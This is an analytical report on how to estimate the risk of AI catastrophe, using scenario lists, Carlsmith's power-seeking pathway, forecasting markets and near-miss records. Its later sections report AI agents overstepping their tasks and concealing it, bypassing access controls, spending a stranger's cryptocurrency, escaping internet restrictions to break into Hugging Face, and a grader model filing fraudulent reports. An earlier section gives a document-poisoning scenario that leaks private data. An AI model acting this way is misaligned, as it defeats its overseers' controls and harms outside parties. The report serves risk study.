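Suppose an analyst lists three scenarios for a new technology: a 1 per cent chance of an accident that kills ten people, a 0.1 per cent chance of one that kills 1,000, and a 0.01 per cent chance of one that kills a million. Adding the chances, starting with the worst scenario, gives a 0.01 per cent chance of at least a million deaths, 0.11 per cent of at least 1,000, and 1.11 per cent of at least ten. Kaplan and Garrick regarded that whole series, drawn as a curve, as the risk. The average is about 101 deaths, but that figure alone doesn't show that 100 of them come from the least likely scenario.

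Kaplan (1997) recalled that he and Garrick put a small "c" after the closing bracket, for "complete", because they wanted all the possible scenarios. They completed the list with the "other" line. They also answered critics who distrusted any finite list by arguing that the alternatives to building a reactor have unlisted dangers too, so a gap in the list can't by itself favour one choice over another. An AI company could make the same argument to people who want it to stop. But the argument works only if the gaps are about the same size, and the list of dangers is probably more complete for a familiar technology than for a new one.

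Kaplan and Garrick proposed putting a number on "other" by applying Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, to the fact that nothing unlisted has happened yet. This is somewhat useful for nuclear plants, because an analyst can pool the experience of many similar reactors, but much less useful for AI. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that unlisted AI catastrophes happen once in 100 years or once in 1,000 years. Four years without one would have a probability of 96.1 per cent at the higher rate and 99.6 per cent at the lower, so belief in the higher rate should fall only from 50 to 49 per cent. Even that change assumes that the AI systems of the past four years resemble the ones in the forecast.

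### One pathway in six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote one of the best-known scenario arguments about AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke a single pathway to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.
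2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
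6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent.

When the probabilities of six equally likely claims are multiplied together, each must be about 61 per cent to give an overall risk of 5 per cent, and about 68 per cent to give 10 per cent. Raising each probability by seven points therefore doubles the estimated risk, and most people could not justify choosing one figure over the other.

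Carlsmith writes that there are many other ways to worry about AI, and his 5 per cent estimate covers only scenarios in which all six of his claims are true. He doesn't estimate the probability of the other scenarios, so anyone who quotes 5 per cent as the chance of an AI catastrophe is assigning them a probability of zero.

### A wide search

Carlsmith examined one pathway in depth, while *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) aims for breadth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

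The assessors work through a list of an AI system's features in four groups: its capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they imagine the highest level the system could plausibly reach, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from the system's mistakes and from its success at something people don't want.

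The assessors then turn the most serious harms into scenarios, working forwards from the feature or backwards from the damage. In one example, an AI assistant answers questions by searching a library of documents. Someone plants a document with misleading contents or hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the library. It later retrieves the document while answering a routine question and sends private data to an outsider.

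Assessors give each scenario a severity from 1 to 6 and a likelihood from 0 to 8, where each likelihood is a broad band of odds. They choose the band by multiplying the chances of the steps in the scenario. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a dangerous ability, a 10 per cent chance that someone then misuses it, and a 2 per cent chance that the misuse does serious harm, the scenario has a probability of 0.1 per cent. A fixed table converts the severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the assessors report the highest level of any scenario. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the higher estimate.

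Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm. They recommend searching widely and leaving ample room for risks that nobody has thought of. But they don't describe an "other" line with its own risk level, so whoever reads the report has to decide how much room to leave.

The method reports the highest level so that a severe scenario does not disappear in an average, but this ignores how many scenarios there are. Ten independent scenarios with a 1 per cent chance each give a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one happens, yet the report would show the same level as for one of them alone. An assessor can also lower the level by accident, by dividing one scenario with a 1 per cent chance into ten with a 0.1 per cent chance each. A careful reader could notice this, because the assessors also produce a grid that counts the scenarios at each severity and likelihood.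 When Wisakanto and colleagues published the method, users had only begun to test it, so it had no record of finding real accidents to compare with HAZOP's.

Other researchers describe pathways to harm without giving numerical estimates. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk by a hazard, an event and a consequence, with a flowchart for one example scenario. This avoids false precision, but readers have to guess how much of the risk the example represents.

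*The AI risk repository* (2024), from MIT, is a simpler kind of list. It had 967 entries when Rao and colleagues compared it with incidents, and now has 1,725, drawn from 74 existing frameworks. Its compilers sort the entries by seven areas of harm and by cause: whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the system is in use. The entries answer only the first of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, usually with a heading. Different writers describe the same danger in different words, so the growth from 967 to 1,725 entries does not mean that the list covers nearly twice as much. The compilers started the project to deal with that confusion.

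### Steps that someone can test

The main argument for detailed scenarios is that people can test some of the steps that might lead to humanity losing power by 2070, even though nobody can test the overall prediction today. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that AI developers describe, in measurable steps, how a model's abilities or tendencies could lead to harm, then use those steps to choose tests and safeguards.

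*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) applies this approach to a chain of claims much like Carlsmith's. One claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Laboratories can already test a model for this knowledge. If the model shows no sign of it, a pathway that depends on it becomes less likely, and nobody has to reassess the other steps.

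A scenario can also be useful when most of it is wrong, because blocking any one step stops a pathway, and the same safeguard may stop others. A rule that keeps AI models off the internet during tests blocks every pathway that needs the internet, including those nobody has listed. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted such a rule for training and evaluation after its models misbehaved in 2026.

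The method has a weakness that Wisakanto and colleagues point out in today's AI testing. A tester who fails to get a model to do something dangerous has not proved that it can't. Testing the listed steps also takes time and money away from searching for others, and a developer whose model has passed 50 tests may feel safer than the results justify.

### Starting from the outcome

Other forecasters doubt that an AI disaster would follow the pathway someone wrote down. The first deaths give this view some support, since most of those with a clear grade scored 2, meaning that somebody had written down part of the pathway. Anyone who had multiplied the probabilities of the written steps would have calculated the probability of a somewhat different accident. A forecast of "a million deaths from AI" includes every pathway by definition. It also takes less work than listing scenarios, and if it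 has a date, people can eventually check whether it was right.

Samotsvety (2024), a team of experienced forecasters, published six members' probabilities of 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 per cent for an AI catastrophe. The highest was 40 times the lowest, and one forecaster said their own estimate moved between 0.2 and 20 per cent. The team's combined estimate was 9.7 per cent, which matches the geometric mean of the odds. An ordinary average would be 17.3 per cent, almost twice as high.

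Another forecaster's note shows that scenarios are hard to avoid. The forecaster put the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years at about 40 per cent, and the chance that it would kill a million people, if it arrived, at about 70 per cent, which gives a combined chance of about 28 per cent. This two-step scenario leaves out any AI that kills a million people without being superintelligent. People who start from outcomes would normally rely on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. This outcome has no base rate, so they fall back on whichever pathways they can imagine.

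One way to find a base rate is to start with catastrophes of every kind. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a failure of AI. The median answer of 368 forecasters was 35 per cent. If the chance of any such catastrophe were 10 per cent, the chance of one due to AI failure would be 3.5 per cent. Past wars and pandemics are some guide to the overall chance, but there is no historical record from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI.

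### Questions with a deadline

Forecasting sites have several questions about harm from AI on a smaller scale, and their rules determine what the forecasts mean.

| Question | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, before 2032 | An event that an AI malfunction sets off, with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | 80% in October 2025 |
| Metaculus, before 2032 | The same, with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 40% in October 2025 |
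| Manifold, a site for betting with play money | A single event with 100 deaths or $1 billion of losses, as a direct result of an advanced AI's decisions or output | Not used here |
| Manifold, by 2027 | Deaths or damage within three days, with AI as the primary cause | 64% that it stays below 100 deaths or $100 million |

The 80 per cent from Metaculus is the forecast probability that AI will kill 100 people or cause $1 billion of damage, and a large software failure could cause that much damage without hurting anyone. The second Metaculus question raises the thresholds to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, so damage alone is much less likely to meet them. That makes its 40 per cent the better guide to deaths. A Samotsvety member quoted 25 per cent in 2024 for what seems to be the same question, so forecasters had become more worried within about a year.

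The rules also exclude some pathways. The Manifold question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is about a single event, so damage that accumulates over several incidents doesn't count. Its writer says a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves would count. But the deaths in the lawsuits against OpenAI happened one at a time, over many months, and the rule could easily exclude them even if they reached 100. The word "malfunction" in the Metaculus questions raises a similar problem, because an AI that helps an attacker exactly as asked has not malfunctioned. So someone who starts from the outcome can still miss the actual pathway by writing a rule that doesn't fit it.

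Some forecasting questions close too soon to matter for disasters. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) gave forecasters until the end of 2024. Their final forecast was 0.4 per cent, and the answer was no. One such result is little evidence of their skill, since a forecast of 10 per cent would also have leaned the right way, and it provides no information about deaths.

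### Long chains and alternative routes

Even people who favour scenarios disagree about whether a long chain of steps makes a risk look too small or too large.

Carlsmith's estimate may be too low because it covers only one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power because of problems with their objectives. A person could instead order a well-behaved system to seize power for them, which would bypass the third and fourth claims. If three independent routes each have a 5 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³), and an analyst who studied only one would report about a third of that. People are also reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, which lowers the combined estimate. Six steps at 95 per cent each come to 74 per cent, but at 80 per cent each they come to 26 per cent.

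One objection to listing scenarios is that a good story makes each step seem more likely than it is. Support theory predicts this, because describing an event in detail brings evidence for it to mind. Telling the steps in order adds to the effect, since each seems to follow from the one before. If a pathway has six steps, each with a true chance of 50 per cent once the earlier ones have happened, the whole pathway has a 1.6 per cent chance. An analyst who put each step at 61 per cent would report 5 per cent, more than three times too much. On this view, adding more pathways can make the overall estimate worse, because the chance of each is exaggerated too.

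Both effects are real, and Carlsmith urges caution about putting probabilities on an argument with many steps. A forecaster can at least check for contradictions. AI catastrophe as a whole can't be less likely than one pathway to it, so somebody who gives Carlsmith's pathway 10 per cent and all AI catastrophes together 5 per cent has made a mistake. The check doesn't show which number to change. It would be most useful if different people answered the two questions, because one person who saw both would adjust one answer to fit the other.

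### If the list holds only part of the risk

Suppose an analyst has listed every pathway to an AI catastrophe that anyone on the team could think of, and the probabilities add up to 2 per cent. If the pathways don't overlap, the total risk depends on how much of the true probability they cover:

total = listed probability / share covered

| Share of the true probability on the list | Total risk | Residual category |
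|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 66% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 33% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 18% |

If coverage is between 33 and 66 per cent, the total is between about 3 and 6 per cent. Using the middle of the coverage range underestimates the expected total. If 33 and 66 per cent are equally likely, the expected total is 4.5 per cent, but dividing by the average coverage gives 4.0.

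The range also affects how much safeguards can reduce the total risk. If safeguards cut the listed risk by 90 per cent and leave the unlisted risk unchanged, the total falls by about 60 per cent when coverage is high, from 3.0 to 1.2 per cent, but by only about 30 per cent when it is low, from 6.1 to 4.3 per cent.

In the Finnish comparison of hazard analyses with chemical accidents, the methods would have found 33 per cent of the management contributors and 66 per cent of the physical ones. These figures don't show how much of the risk from AI a list of scenarios would cover, because Suokas and Pyy gave each contributor the same weight, whether it was common or rare. Suppose there are three pathways and an analyst lists two, with a combined probability of 2 per cent. The analyst has found 67 per cent of the pathways. The list covers only 17 per cent of the risk (2/12) if the third pathway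 has a probability of 10 per cent, but more than 99 per cent if the third has a probability of 0.01 per cent.

The Finnish researchers also studied plants of a type that engineers had run for decades, and the accidents had already happened. Nobody knows whether an analyst of future AI would do better or worse. The calculation therefore shows how sensitive a total is to omissions, but it does not estimate AI risk. Its starting figure of 2 per cent is also invented.

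### From one death to a catastrophe

Forecasters who can't measure coverage for AI may not be able to learn it from first deaths either. First deaths come mostly from frequent pathways, while most of the harm in a catastrophe forecast can lie in a very rare one, so forecasters could study every ordinary AI death and learn nothing about the rare pathway. In the second Manifold question in the table, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, traders gave a 64 per cent chance to fewer than 100 deaths or $100 million of damage, but their mean forecast was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. They put 5 per cent on the top band, above 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. Even if every other band is counted at its upper limit, the top band supplies at least 96 per cent of the expected harm. Only a few people seem to have traded, so the forecast deserves little weight, but any forecast of this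 shape has most of its expected harm in an unlikely outcome.

Carlsmith also contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with the AI systems in his catastrophe pathway, which actively work against the people trying to stop them. A record of accidents without such opposition, like the cracked propeller that killed Selfridge, may overstate how well safeguards would work against a system that looks for ways around them.

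Forecasters can learn more from a first death when a large accident could happen in the same way. Elevator ropes wear out one at a time, but a company can change a chatbot for all its users on the same day, so a fault that once killed one person could reach very many others. Forecasters can also learn about the company. If it has twice left a written warning unanswered, they have reason to lower the probability that its other safeguards will work. This usually changes the step in a scenario where somebody notices and intervenes.

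### Near misses

Near misses, in which events follow part of a pathway to harm but stop before anyone is hurt, are more common than deaths and can include steps from rare pathways. AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, have produced many near misses.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each case on how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it did to conceal this. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped and acted to conceal it. METR also marks the incidents that came close to the severity needed for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which an agent runs without its developer's control. This usefully connects near misses to a forecast by showing how far each one got along a listed scenario. None of the agents effectively disabled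 a monitor or erased the logs, so that step of the scenario had not yet happened.

Between September and mid-October 2026, OpenAI published accounts of 19 of its own incidents. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed figures, although it had questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. The AI model grading its work did not consistently mark it down. In another incident, a model spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to finish a task. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports. The grading failures are probably the most useful entries for a forecaster because they describe how well a safeguard was working, as Uber's disciplinary files did in the Tempe case.

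The most serious case came before those disclosures, in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got round the controls that kept them off the internet during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It admits that a team had seen early signs in late May, but that the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July did not see the importance of those signs.

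The foresight scale can also grade a near miss. The OECD's AI monitor uses the label "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so, a narrower meaning of "hazard" than the one in this report. In December 2025 it applied the label to OpenAI's warning that its next models could carry out complex intrusions (OECD, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025). On its own, that warning scores 1 for the July incident. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the incident followed naturally from two things people already knew: AI models had been cheating on tests for years, and they had recently become excellent hackers. If both were already in writing, the score is 2.

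The score could be higher within OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely paralleled the July incident, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. An internal account of the wiki episode written before July would raise the score to 3. As with the Japanese car makers and their robots, other companies could not have learned from the episode because nobody had told them about it.

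These records have serious gaps. OpenAI's reporting is voluntary and the industry has no common standard (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). METR picked 18 of its 44 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests. It also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

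The records also rarely include the number of tasks that went well. During one training run, an OpenAI model left itself notes 27 times telling it not to be subservient to humans. A researcher at the company called this relatively infrequent, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how many tasks the model attempted. A rising count may also mean only that the company is looking harder. If monitors catch 20 per cent of incidents one year and 40 per cent the next, the count doubles even if the models behave no worse.

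All four incidents that OpenAI added in October had happened in June, but the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. If a forecaster had asked OpenAI in July for a full list of its near misses, even an honest answer would have left out those three.
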